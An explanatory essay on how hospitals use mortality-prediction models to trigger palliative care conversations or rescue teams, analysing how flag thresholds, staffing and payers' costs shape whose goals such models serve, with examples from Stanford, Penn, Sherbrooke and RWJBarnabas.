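# Whose objective a hospital mortality-prediction model serves when patients, clinicians and institutions disagree

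## How hospitals act on predictions of death

A mortality-prediction model is a computer program that uses a patient's medical record to estimate the chance that the patient will die within a set period, often six months or a year. Many hospitals in the United States use these estimates to identify patients whom a clinician should ask about the care they want as their illness gets worse. Staff decide how high the risk must be before anyone acts, who is told and what that person should do next. Depending on those decisions, the same estimate can lead to a conversation, a visit from a specialist or a referral to hospice.

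### Palliative care, hospice and two kinds of talk

Palliative care aims to relieve pain and other symptoms and to improve quality of life. The World Health Organization's *Palliative care* defines it as care that starts early in an illness, alongside other treatment, and is intended neither to hasten nor to postpone death. A patient can therefore receive it during a course of chemotherapy.

Hospice is narrower than palliative care, which is given in addition to other treatment. In the United States, patients usually have to give up some treatment to enter hospice. Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people over 65, pays for hospice when doctors certify that the patient has six months or less to live. The patient must also accept comfort care in place of care meant to cure, and sign a statement choosing hospice over other Medicare-covered treatment for the terminal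 illness. The patient can change their mind later.

Advance care planning means finding out and writing down what a patient wants in case they later cannot speak for themselves. It may produce a legal document naming someone to decide for them, or a medical order, such as a do-not-resuscitate order. A serious illness conversation is a structured talk in which a clinician asks a patient what they understand about their condition, what matters most to them and what care they would want. The answers can guide current as well as future treatment, and the conversation doesn't have to produce a document. *Looking Beyond Mortality Prediction*, a study from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, notes that any clinician can do both, whereas some needs require a specialist palliative care or hospice team.

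### From the record to the bedside

Stanford Hospital built one of the best-documented systems. *Can machine learning bring more humanity to health care?* (Newby, 2018), a feature that Stanford published, follows a "Patient X" who arrives at nine in the evening. At midnight a program reads the patient's age, sex, and the past year's diagnosis codes, prescriptions, billing codes and admissions. It groups these by how recent they are and computes the probability that the patient will die in the next three to twelve months.

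In the morning Stephanie Harman, a palliative care physician, gets an email listing newly admitted patients whose predicted probability of death is 90% or higher. The email doesn't include the patients' names or the reasons for the predictions. Harman reads the records, decides whether each patient has palliative needs, and on a typical day discusses two or three of them with the doctors in charge of their care. No one raises palliative care with a patient until after that discussion.

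Newby also describes the kind of conversation that can follow a flag, but doesn't say whether the program had flagged this patient. He was 79 and had come in overnight with pneumonia, on top of heart disease, diabetes and emphysema. Harman asked what he hoped for if he could not get better. His wife had recently had a stroke, and he doubted she could look after him. But he wanted to be with her at the end, even if that meant a shorter life, a preference that no diagnosis code would have revealed. The staff spent hours finding a home hospice service that could make this possible.

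Stanford's later system covers more patients, and its predictions pass through fewer people before reaching the clinicians who treat them. Stanford Medicine's *Use of Machine Learning, EHR Design and Reporting* (2023) describes a model that rescores every admitted patient every 24 hours. Its designers set the threshold to flag roughly the riskiest quarter of general medicine patients. Between July 2020 and January 2022 it flagged 2,627 of 11,881 hospital stays, or 22%. In an earlier check on past admissions, 60% of flagged patients had died within a year. The flag appears in the record system as a recommendation, under the heading "Recommended for Advance Care Planning", and every clinician at Stanford can see it, according to Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*. Harman's email, by contrast, went to one specialist,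 who could drop a name without anyone else knowing it had been there.

On Sunday nights, doctors at Stanford's cancer clinics receive a list of the coming week's patients with metastatic cancer, each with the model's predicted survival time. Patients predicted to live two years or less, and whose doctors have not recorded a conversation about prognosis, go into a high-priority section. Trained lay staff called care coaches then phone those patients and work through a standard conversation guide, leaving out prognosis, which the doctor is supposed to discuss. Stanford advised the doctors not to use the predictions to choose treatment.

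### Why the models predict death

Stanford wanted to find patients who would benefit from palliative care, but medical records have no field for that. In *Improving palliative care with deep learning*, the paper behind Harman's list, Avati, Jung and colleagues (2018) conceded that the criteria might be impossible to state exactly. Deaths have recorded dates, so they instead trained a model to predict from a patient's record for the past year whether the patient would die within the next twelve months.

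The team selected 221,284 patients with enough history from the records of about two million people. Of these patients, 15,713 had died. For each patient, the team fixed a "prediction date" and hid everything after it. They turned each patient's remaining records into 13,654 input numbers, mostly counts of how often each code appeared in four periods of the preceding year. They then trained a neural network (a model made of many layers of simple adjustable calculations) by adjusting its weights until its probabilities fitted what had happened to these patients.

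For patients who had died, the team placed the prediction date between three and twelve months before death. They reasoned that less than three months leaves too little time for palliative care to get started. Beyond twelve months, they thought, prediction gets harder, and palliative care is a limited resource better used for more immediate needs. Because that last reason concerns staffing, the outcome the model learns to predict includes a judgment about how a hospital should use scarce specialists.

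Hospitals had a decent case for using a program to find patients who need palliative care. Newby cites a study in which 343 physicians estimated how long the patients they had referred to hospice would live. Only 20% of the estimates were accurate, and the physicians overestimated survival by a factor of five. Palliative teams also have too few staff to read every chart. Avati and colleagues quote an estimate that 7 to 8% of hospital admissions need palliative care and fewer than half of those get it.

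Death within a year is an imperfect stand-in for needing palliative care. At the cut-off where nine in ten flagged patients did die within the year, the Stanford model caught about a third of those who would die. The palliative team reviewed 50 randomly chosen charts from this flagged group and judged every patient suitable for referral, including any who had lived longer than a year. Avati and colleagues took this as support for using death as the proxy. The review does support referring flagged patients, but it could not find unflagged patients who had a low risk of death and terrible symptoms. The team also noted that people going through painful curative treatment, such as a bone marrow transplant, can use palliative care. *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling*, a 2021 trial protocol, calls mortality a "substandard" proxy because many patients at risk of dying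 do not need palliative care and many at low risk would benefit from it.

The Brigham study compared a one-year mortality tool with the judgement of 20 primary care doctors, of 66 invited, who assessed their own patients without knowing how the tool had classed them. The doctors thought a serious illness conversation was appropriate for 179 of 284 patients. The tool flagged 123 of those and missed 56, and it flagged another 22 for whom the doctors saw no need. Of the 123 patients identified by both, the doctors thought 117 would benefit from advance care planning, 35 from a specialist palliative consultation and 17 from a discussion of hospice. A high one-year risk is therefore a fair sign that someone should talk to the patient, but a poor sign that the patient belongs in hospice. These findings rest on the doctors' opinions, as nobody asked the patients.

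Cancer doctors were harder to convince. *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Manz and colleagues, 2019) reports that 15 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania received weekly printed lists of patients with at least a 30% predicted risk of dying within six months. The clinicians assessed 171 of these patients and thought 100 were appropriate for a conversation about goals. The average predicted risk was almost the same for those 100 patients (67%) as for the rest (64%), so the clinicians were probably basing their decisions on something other than the risk score. Penn later tested reminders based on such predictions in randomized trials.

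### What each party may want

Patients differ in what they want, and their wishes sometimes change within a month. Some want to live as long as medicine allows. Others put comfort first, or being able to walk and think clearly, and some would rather not hear a forecast at all. About 80% of Americans would like to spend their final days at home if possible, but only about 20% do, according to figures that Avati and colleagues cite. Whether it is possible depends partly on families, who do much of the nursing at home and have hopes and fears of their own. The 79-year-old's relatives were too overwhelmed to bring up the end of his life.

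Clinicians mostly want to give good care but have too little time. Stanford Medicine lists lack of time, uncertainty about prognosis and the emotional difficulty of the subject among the reasons they put off talks about death. They can also lose trust if they raise death too early or clumsily, and some clinicians' income depends on how much they treat. A flag from the model can help. Harman told Newby that it gives doctors "an excuse" to bring the matter up.

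Hospitals exist to care for the sick, but they also have to manage budgets, a fixed number of beds and their public reputations. In 2017 Stanford's leaders noticed more hospital deaths than expected and identified a lack of documented conversations as a key cause. The program to encourage those conversations followed in 2018. The results Stanford later reported for the pilot group included a lower in-hospital mortality index, which is the number of deaths in the hospital divided by the number expected from patients' recorded illness. Deaths at home do not count in that index, so the hospital's interest matched that of the man who wanted to go home.

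Payers, chiefly Medicare and private insurers, want to hold down spending, much of which goes to care near the end of life. *Assessing Statewide All-Cause Future One-Year Mortality*, a 2018 paper, cites an estimate that a quarter of Medicare's costs, $150 billion a year, goes to patients in their last year. But people can identify a patient's last year only in hindsight, and some of that money was spent on patients who had a real chance of recovery.

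Who gains financially when a patient chooses less treatment depends on how the payer pays for care. Under fee-for-service, doctors and hospitals receive money for each service, so another scan or round of chemotherapy brings in revenue. Under a shared-savings contract, the payer sets a spending benchmark for a group of patients, and the health system keeps part of the savings if care costs less than that. If the benchmark is $100 million, care costs $96 million and the contract splits the savings evenly, the health system gains $2 million. A system with both kinds of contract can therefore lose or make money when a patient declines treatment, depending on which contract covers that patient. Staff at Mass General Brigham, the Brigham's parent system, estimated that 15 more hospice referrals a year at one hospital would save $411,825, Fierce Healthcare reported.

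### Older scores and present use

Doctors were scoring the risk of death long before machine learning. APACHE, whose widely used second version dates from 1985, sorts intensive-care patients by risk of death using measurements taken around admission. SOFA, from 1996, rates how badly each of several organ systems is failing, and Mokhtari-Dizaji explains in *Forecasting Mortality* that it tracks whether a patient is improving or getting worse. These scores describe people who are already critically ill. Avati and colleagues wanted to find patients months earlier, while they could still discuss what they wanted. Clinicians mainly had the "surprise question" for that: would you be surprised if this patient died within a year? It costs nothing to ask, but across 16 studies that Lu and colleagues cite, it picked out anywhere from 12% to 93% of the patients who went on to die.

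According to the latest federal figures, from the health information technology office ONC, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic record systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Use was much more common among hospitals belonging to a larger system (86%) than among independent ones (37%). The most common use, at about 92% of hospitals with any such software, was predicting the course or risks of inpatients. That category is broader than death, and ONC does not count mortality models separately. A Stanford study, *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, notes that how often hospitals deploy vendors' models, and for what, is usually not public.

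Published studies are a poor guide to how many mortality models are in use. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies, of which 51 concerned predicting death or survival. Only 21 of the 121 had reached prospective deployment or use in a clinical workflow. But many hospitals have access to a mortality model because their record system comes with one. Epic, which holds 41.3% of the inpatient record market, offers an End-of-Life Care Index. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside tests of the index and found a 0.76 chance that it ranks a patient who dies above one who survives, compared with Epic's own figure of 0.89. Random ranking would score 0.5. According to *Responsible AI in Action*, Kaiser Permanente Southern California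 added its own data to Epic's index and raised the score among its hospital patients from 0.81 to 0.87 before putting the new model into its record system to support palliative referrals.

Nearly all these systems are trained to predict death within some number of months. Nobody involved is trying to cause death, so knowing the training target is not enough to know what a system is for. Its effective objective, the goal its use actually advances, depends on the threshold for flagging a patient, the action that follows a flag, and what then changes for the patient. The deploying institution, which is the hospital, health system or insurer using the model, usually chooses the threshold and the action. Patients, doctors and institutions often want the same thing, but a patient may want another month of treatment that the doctor doubts will help and the institution would rather not fund. The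 prediction may then serve some of their objectives and not others.

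## How a threshold and a triggered action give a model an effective objective

A model's effective objective is the goal that its use advances. This can be completely different from its training target, the outcome its developers fit it to predict. For example, two hospitals could use the same model, but one could respond to a high predicted risk of death by sending a palliative care doctor and the other by sending an intensive care team.

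Saying that a model "serves" an objective is usually a claim about its effects, and the term "effective objective" is meant only in that sense. If flags lead to fewer days in intensive care and therefore smaller bills, the model serves the payer's interest in spending less, even if everyone involved was thinking only about patients' comfort. A claim about intent needs further evidence, such as a planning document or stated reason showing that someone chose the threshold or the action to get that effect. Intent also belongs to people, not software. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* compares AI to a hammer, a tool for reaching human goals.

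### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a patient has a probability p of being a true case, meaning someone for whom the triggered action is appropriate. Staff either act or don't, and the patient either is a true case or isn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. Two differences between those numbers matter:

- B is the gain from acting on a true case: the utility of a true positive minus the utility of a false negative (a missed case).
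- H is the loss from acting on a false one: the utility of a true negative (someone rightly left alone) minus the utility of a false positive.

Acting gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. So it is worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B).

In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) work through an example with ovarian tumors. They score each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer found and treated, 5 for needless surgery on a benign tumor and 0 for a healthy patient left untreated. The benefit of treating a cancer (B) is then 95 − 15 = 80 and the harm of needless surgery (H) is 5 − 0 = 5, so the treatment threshold is H/(B + H) = 5/85, or about 6%. This rule assumes the model is calibrated,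 meaning that about 30 of every 100 patients given a 30% risk have the disease.

A threshold of 6% means that B is about 16 times H. The ratio doesn't show whether B and H were measured in deaths, dollars or hours, or whose they were. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* points out that the threshold alone leads to the same decisions as the four utilities, so analysts can bypass the utilities. An analyst who does so has still weighted the two kinds of error against each other, without writing the weights down. Wynants and colleagues object for this reason to thresholds that a statistician picks from the data. Choosing the cut-off with the fewest errors, for instance, treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad.

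### Stanford's utilities in dollars

In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) at Stanford stated their utilities explicitly. Before the hospital's advance care planning program went live, they simulated what it might achieve. They measured utility as the negative of health spending in the six months after a patient left the hospital, so lower spending counted as higher utility.

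| | Advance care planning done | Not done |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate for the patient | −$28,613 (true positive) | −$37,085 (false negative) |
| Not appropriate | −$14,970 (false positive) | −$11,646 (true negative) |

B is therefore $8,472 and H is $3,324. The threshold is 3,324 / 11,796, or about 28%.

The top row comes from a randomized trial of palliative care consultations by Gade and colleagues, with data from 2002 and 2003. Including the price of the consultation, patients who had one cost $4,855 less over six months than those who didn't. Jung and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The trial tested visits by palliative care specialists, whereas Stanford planned to have its general medicine teams hold the conversations. For the bottom row, Jung and colleagues used half a year's average spending by Americans in poor health, and added the price of a consultation for those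 who got one needlessly. The average spending cancels out in the subtraction, so H is only the price of a consultation.

Frightening a patient with the conversation adds nothing to H, and B includes only money saved. A conversation that helps someone die at home as they wished raises B only if dying at home was cheaper, and one that leads someone to ask for another expensive round of treatment lowers B. So 28% is roughly the break-even point for whoever pays the bills.

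The researchers used dollars because a trial had measured them, not because they aimed to save money. They call this a "convenience view" and say the method would work equally well with units of unwanted care avoided or patient comfort, if standard figures existed. They also write that the "true goal" is care that matches what patients want, which later spending doesn't capture. Stanford set its live threshold to flag the riskiest quarter of patients and didn't use this calculation. But a hospital that adopted the 28% cut-off would be running a program tuned to spending, whatever its staff intended.

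The 28% also refers to the chance that a particular nurse would judge a patient appropriate for advance care planning, not to the patient's risk of death. To decide who was a true case, Jung and colleagues had an experienced palliative care nurse read patients' charts and say whether death within a year would be a surprise. A "no" counted as appropriate for advance care planning, and the nurse gave that answer for 29.2% of the 178 patients in the analysis. The model estimates the chance of dying, which may differ from the chance that the nurse would say no. To find the best cut-off, Jung and colleagues tried every possible one in simulation instead of using the formula.

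The 28% threshold is also too sensitive to errors in the utilities for any hospital to defend it as the economically correct number. Jung and colleagues raised and lowered each of the four utilities by 10%, and the best achievable result stayed between −$15,800 and −$19,300 per patient. But the same changes can move the threshold in the formula to anywhere between 4% and 76%, because B and H are small differences between large numbers. Those are the extremes, and the threshold wouldn't move at all if all four utilities were wrong by the same percentage.

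A 10% threshold, which Penn used in its trial of reminders to cancer clinicians, implies that B is nine times H. With H at $3,324, a well-timed conversation would have to save about $29,900. That is four fifths of total spending on a patient who needed the conversation and never had it, so savings alone would probably not justify the threshold. Such a low threshold makes more sense if one thinks that missing the chance to ask a dying person what they want is much worse than asking someone too early.

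### The same rule with patients' values

The rule works the same way with a patient's own utilities. The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary points.

| Patient | B | H | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants above all to be at home at the end | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Would value the talk if dying, but a needless one would mean weeks of fear | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| Wants every treatment and no forecast | −4 | 6 | none |

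Suppose each of the three patients has a 30% chance of being what the hospital counts as a true case. A hospital with a 28% threshold flags all three, but by the patients' own values, only the first should be flagged. If each had a 20% chance, the hospital would flag none of them, and the first patient would lose out by not being flagged.

For the third patient, B is negative because the conversation makes things worse even if the patient is dying. Acting changes this patient's utility by −4p − 6(1 − p), which ranges from −6 when p is zero to −4 when p is one. The formula gives a threshold of 300%, which no probability can reach. A more accurate model wouldn't help, because the conversation would make things worse even if it were certain that the patient would die soon. A different action might help, such as asking only who should speak for the patient in an emergency, or first asking whether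 they want to discuss the future at all.

Wynants and colleagues note that doctors' estimates of such utilities tend to differ from patients', and that the patients' views ultimately matter more. They recommend telling patients the risk itself where there is time to discuss it, so that patients can set their own thresholds. Stanford's system doesn't allow for that. Li, Smith and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using AI to Empower Collaborative Team Workflows* that the designers showed staff only whether a patient was above the threshold. The designers thought this was simpler, and they hadn't optimized the model for calibration, so the exact percentages might have misled people. The precaution is reasonable, but a doctor who knows that a patient would want the talk only at a very high risk can't tell from the flag whether the risk is that high.

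Thresholds are also hard to explain to patients. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, patients had trouble understanding why a tool recommended a mental health referral above a 30% risk rather than some other level.

If the conversation harmed no one and used no resources, H would be zero and so would the threshold. Staff would talk to every patient, and the hospital wouldn't need a model. The harm to most patients may well be small, so staff time probably accounts for much of H.

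### When staff time sets the threshold

Taseen and Ethier (2021), in *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, analyzed a similar system for two hospitals in Sherbrooke, Quebec, without assigning dollar values. They counted a benefit whenever a patient in the last year of life had their wishes about resuscitation on record, and they counted clinicians' time as the burden. They considered harm to patients minimal, so they set the threshold by workload, with alerts for 10% of eligible admissions, or about six a day. With their best model, that put the cut-off at a 48% predicted risk of dying within a year.

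The patients' own choices suggested a much lower threshold. Among patients with a recorded preference, most did not want resuscitation once their predicted risk passed 10 to 15%. These preferences are only a rough guide to who would want the conversation, since they come from people who had already had one. Taseen and Ethier thought patients would probably accept a threshold in that range, since they have "little to lose and much to gain", but it would have triggered alerts for more than half of admissions.

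Clinicians had recorded resuscitation wishes in 2,599 hospital stays by patients who died within a year and in 5,049 stays by patients who didn't. Taseen and Ethier also took this to mean that clinicians acted as though missing a dying patient was 1.9 times as bad as having a needless conversation. In the formula, that ratio gives a threshold of about 34%. The true threshold is probably lower, because 1.9 is an average over all these patients. If clinicians start with the sickest, the last patient they decide to talk to is less likely to be dying than the average one.

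The same hospitals could have had a threshold of 10 to 15%, 34% or 48%, depending on whether they based it on patients' choices, clinicians' habits or the available hours. Someone who inferred the hospitals' priorities from the 48% threshold alone would conclude that they considered a needless conversation almost as bad as a missed one, which Taseen and Ethier did not believe.

I think a shortage of staff does raise H, because time spent with one patient is unavailable to others. Wynants and colleagues make a similar point about long waiting lists. But the size of this increase depends on how many people the hospital employs for the work, so the hospital can raise or lower the threshold through its staffing budget without anyone discussing what the conversations are worth.

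Jung and colleagues estimated how much limited staff time reduces the benefit of an advance care planning program. Stanford's general medicine service admitted an average of 9.4 patients a day. If staff could complete planning for only one patient a day, the program would achieve just under half of its best-case benefit. With capacity for three a day, it would achieve only about two thirds once the simulation included patients who decline and patients who go home too soon. More than half of stays last three days or less, and arranging a family meeting takes time. Reaching half of the missed patients after discharge would raise the benefit to 76% of the best case. At every staffing level they tried, this follow-up did more good than adding capacity for one more hospital patient a day.

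When the program went live, Stanford's target was a documented conversation for 10% of flagged patients. With about 138 flagged stays a month, staff could meet it with 14 conversations. Li and colleagues say that the records probably miss some conversations, and that they set the target low because the talks take a long time and are less urgent than other hospital work. Still, how doctors and therapists choose among flagged patients may affect who gets a conversation more than the threshold does. The 90% cut-off for Stephanie Harman's morning email probably had as much to do with the time one doctor needed to read all the charts as with values. If it reflected values alone, it would mean that reading one chart needlessly was nine times as bad as missing a patient in need.

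### Similar scores, opposite actions

Stanford tested a second prediction system on some of the same general medicine wards, using Epic's Deterioration Index, a score that updates every 15 minutes. According to The Hospitalist, the index predicts whether a patient will need a rapid response team (critical care staff who come to the bedside when a patient gets worse), move to intensive care, have a cardiac arrest or die. Stanford checked it on events 6 to 18 hours ahead, whereas its mortality model covers the next year. The scores measure different things, but both identify patients who are likely to do badly, and both could easily flag a frail person with pneumonia.

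The mortality flag prompts staff to talk with the patient about what they want. The deterioration flag prompts the nurse and doctor to meet and work out how to stop the decline. Their checklist for that meeting includes transfer to a higher level of care, a consultation with the intensive care team, a goals-of-care discussion and a family meeting. The deterioration flag can therefore lead toward rescue or palliation, depending on what the nurse and doctor decide.

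*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) evaluated this kind of alert in four general medicine units at one academic hospital by comparing patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. These patients should be nearly alike except for the alert, so the comparison gives stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after study. The alerts reduced escalations of care by 10.4 percentage points, though with a wide margin of error (0.8 to 20.1 points). An escalation meant a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. By that definition, a patient who stayed out of intensive care counts as a success whether early treatment prevented the transfer or the patient decided against it.

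RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, used the same index more clearly for rescue. Its software alerted rapid response teams directly when a patient reached the highest-risk category, which *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) gives as a score above 60. The evaluation covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the share of these patients who died in the hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the system went in, and that the risk-adjusted odds of death fell 18%. Rapid response teams saw patients in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

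Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes in the hospitals may explain part of the fall. The researchers credit staff training, greater awareness and alerts together. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". Nearly a quarter of these patients had been dying in the hospital. Another hospital might have sent a palliative care team to patients with that risk. RWJBarnabas sent critical care staff, so the score served the goal of keeping patients alive.

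The action also changes how much harm a false alarm does. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* presents a model for predicting in-hospital deaths among neurological intensive care patients. Nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high risk survived to discharge. That many false alarms may be tolerable if the flag only prompts closer monitoring, but if it prompts doctors to withdraw life support, a false alarm could kill a patient who would have survived. The paper therefore warns against using its threshold to trigger any limit on treatment. In the formula, H rises from a few minutes of a nurse's time to a life, which pushes the threshold toward 100%.

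Rescue also complicates the formula because it is meant to lower a patient's risk of dying, while a talk about their wishes leaves that risk roughly unchanged. *The threshold model revisited* argues that the classic rule applies only when the probability of disease and the probability of the outcome are independent, and it proposes a second threshold for other cases. Two patients might each have a 40% risk of dying this week, one from a treatable infection and the other from advanced cancer. Their scores are identical, but rescue can help the first a great deal and the second perhaps very little. When rescue works, the patient survives and the alert looks like a false alarm in the records, which is one reason accuracy figures can't show what a hospital is using a model for.

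### Where the objective sits

This approach puts the hospital's values in the threshold and the action, outside the model. An engineer could instead try to put them inside the model by penalizing some errors more than others during training. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether that works.

The researchers trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, on the assumption that missing a case was 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They trained one set of networks with those weights built into the loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training. They trained the other set with an ordinary loss function and applied the 99-to-1 weights to the finished predictions. Over five runs, the second method did better by 7% on average, even on the weighted score that the first set had trained on. The final classifications improved by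 about 6%.

A model has to learn which X-rays look like pneumonia as well as what to report, and heavy weights interfere with learning the first. If pneumonia cases are weighted 99 to 1, the best output is 92% for an X-ray with a true 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for one with a 50% chance. Telling the two X-rays apart reduces the training loss only a little, so the model learns less about the difference. It reduces the loss more without weights, and the engineer can apply the weights to the model's outputs afterwards with simple arithmetic.

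For two of the other chest conditions Autor and colleagues tested, an enlarged heart and cloudy patches in the lung, the two methods produced equally good final classifications on average. The study also covered only images, not hospital records or predictions of death. Unweighted training did worse than weighted training if nobody applied the weights afterwards, so the values have to be included either during or after training.

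If their finding carries over to mortality models, a hospital would do best to train the model for plain, accurate probabilities and apply its objective afterwards, in what Autor and colleagues call post-processing. This can be as simple as setting a threshold. A hospital can change the threshold quickly without retraining the model, and another hospital can use the same model with a different threshold and action. Autor and colleagues observe that the preferences an engineer builds in could be those of the doctors who use the system, the hospital that buys it or the software company that employs the engineer, but they don't list the patient's.

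Training is not entirely neutral, since a shortage of palliative staff helped set the time window for Stanford's first model. But most of the choice of objective is made later and locally. *Development and Temporal External Validation of a Parsimonious, Interpretable Machine Learning Model*, which presents a six-month mortality model for long-term care homes, leaves each home to set thresholds according to its resources, its palliative care capacity and the preferences of residents and families. In Sherbrooke, patients' choices and staff workload implied very different thresholds, and a home in that position would have to choose between them.

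## The view that clinicians and patients still decide

A hospital can set the threshold for a flag and choose what action follows, but still leave the most important decision to clinicians and patients. If a flag leads only to a conversation, the patient decides what happens next, and the model serves whatever goal the patient names. The University of Pennsylvania researchers who designed the reminders to cancer clinicians have made most of this argument in their papers and interviews.

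### The argument for a prompt

The argument starts with what happens without a model. Most patients with cancer die with no record of a conversation about their goals. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) cites research showing that oncologists fail to recognize more than half of the patients who will die in the next 6 to 12 months. Patients can be too hopeful as well, and Parikh and colleagues (2019) argued that this shared optimism can delay the conversation. Ravi Parikh, an oncologist who co-led the Penn trial, adds in Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations* that doctors may expect the talk to take too long or assume that it can wait.

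Parikh writes in *How Machine Learning Based Nudges Can Improve Cancer Care* that doctors who are unsure of a prognosis may be more likely to choose aggressive treatment. Patients who haven't been asked what they want therefore tend to get more treatment, whether or not they want it. For *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)* (2025), Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues interviewed 19 clinicians about a planned tool that predicts six-month mortality in advanced cancer. One social worker described teams giving eight rounds of treatment to patients who had not woken up, because their families still thought they might recover. According to the social worker, many of those patients died in the hospital, in too much pain to go home.

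The Penn team tried to interrupt this default with a nudge, a prompt that makes one choice easier without forbidding the others. Each week clinicians could see a list of up to six high-risk patients "who may benefit" from a serious illness conversation. They got a text message on the morning of each patient's appointment unless they had ticked a box to opt out. All the clinicians had trained with a structured conversation guide at least three months before the trial. The team counted a conversation the same way whether the patient asked for hospice or for every available treatment.

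The patient's goal takes priority only if clinicians are free to ignore a flag and have time to judge whether it is right. They must then ask about the patient's goals without steering the answer, write it down and act on it. Otherwise, the flag may still do some good, but someone other than the patient will have shaped the goal.

### How often clinicians act on a flag

Penn's clinicians evidently felt free not to act on the reminders. While these were running, clinicians recorded a conversation in 304 of 1,999 encounters with high-risk patients (15.2%, up from 3.6% before), leaving about 85% without one on record. This share can't be treated as an override rate, because Manz and colleagues point out that some conversations probably went unrecorded, that clinicians lacked time, and that the model was wrong about some patients. Their main text gives no count of opt-outs. That count would help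 because ticking the box to opt out is a deliberate decision, while a clinician may ignore a text message only because they are busy.

The trial's figures also imply that clinicians held 328 of the 632 conversations in the reminder period, slightly over half, with patients whom the model had not classed as high risk. No text message had prompted clinicians to talk to those patients, so these conversations are some of the best evidence for the designers' view. Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians had got used to thinking about mortality risk.

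Still, the clinicians were under some pressure. They received a weekly email showing how many conversations they had held in the past four weeks and how they compared with their colleagues. Those below eight and those in the top ten got different messages. A doctor who rightly decided that a patient wasn't ready got no credit for it. The designers can reply that this pressure affects only whether the doctor asks, not how the patient answers.

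Parikh told Relias Media that all clinicians improved but most changed little, and that the increase came mainly from a few physicians "who really bought into the intervention". In *Oncologist phenotypes and associations with response to a machine learning-based intervention* (2022), Li, Manz and colleagues sorted Penn's 42 oncologists into three groups by their work patterns and compared how often each group's high-risk patients had a conversation.

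| Oncologists | Average patients per week | Before reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 low-volume specialists | 9 | 3.1% | 20.7% |
| 9 high-volume doctors, mostly generalists | 53 | 1.9% | 10.7% |
| 28 high-volume specialists | 24 | 2.3% | 7.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that hospitals should make time for these conversations. That is sensible, but lack of time can't fully explain why some doctors responded less, because the busiest doctors responded more than the 28 specialists with half as many patients. The five who responded most had also held the most conversations beforehand, and they had the lowest rate of chemotherapy in patients' last two weeks of life (1.4%, against 6.5% and 7.1%). They may already have believed in these conversations, but with only five doctors and 139 patients in that group, it is hard to say more.

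A patient's chance of being asked therefore depended heavily on their doctor. The designers can fairly point out that every group improved and that almost nobody was asking before. But the old default continued for most flagged patients, and patients can't easily make up for a reluctant doctor. In a trial published in June 2026, a team led by Christopher Manz sent prompts to patients, clinicians, both or neither. EMJ's *‘Nudges’ Foster End-of-Life Conversations in Cancer* (2026) reports that prompting both raised the rate of conversations, and that the clinician's prompt accounted for most of the increase.

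### Whether a score changes a doctor's mind

A clinician who is free to ignore a forecast may still rely on it too much. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 51 oncologists to estimate how long the patients in three written cases of advanced lung cancer would live. The doctors then reread each case with a forecast from an imaginary algorithm. The share of accurate estimates, defined as within a third of a benchmark based on a published index, rose from 54.9% to 75.8%, but only about 1% of the doctors' recommendations on advance care planning or palliative care changed. The doctors named the algorithm as the main influence on their forecast in 19.6% of cases.

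Doctors who accept a forecast and keep their plan are still deciding. But the result is some evidence against the designers' claim that doctors delay conversations partly because they misjudge prognosis, since the doctors' forecasts improved and their decisions stayed the same. The experiment was a weak test of that claim because the doctors had already recommended advance care planning for the sickest patient 98% of the time. In real clinics, they hold these conversations far less often. The designers could reasonably conclude that doctors know they should have these conversations and that a reminder would help them start.

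The form of the forecast also affected doctors' accuracy. Showing them only a survival time in months raised it by 27 percentage points, but telling them only how a patient's outlook compared with their other patients' made almost no difference. Manz and colleagues describe Penn's list as showing names, past conversations and the opt-out box, but not survival times. So the reminders probably worked more by prompting doctors than by correcting their forecasts.

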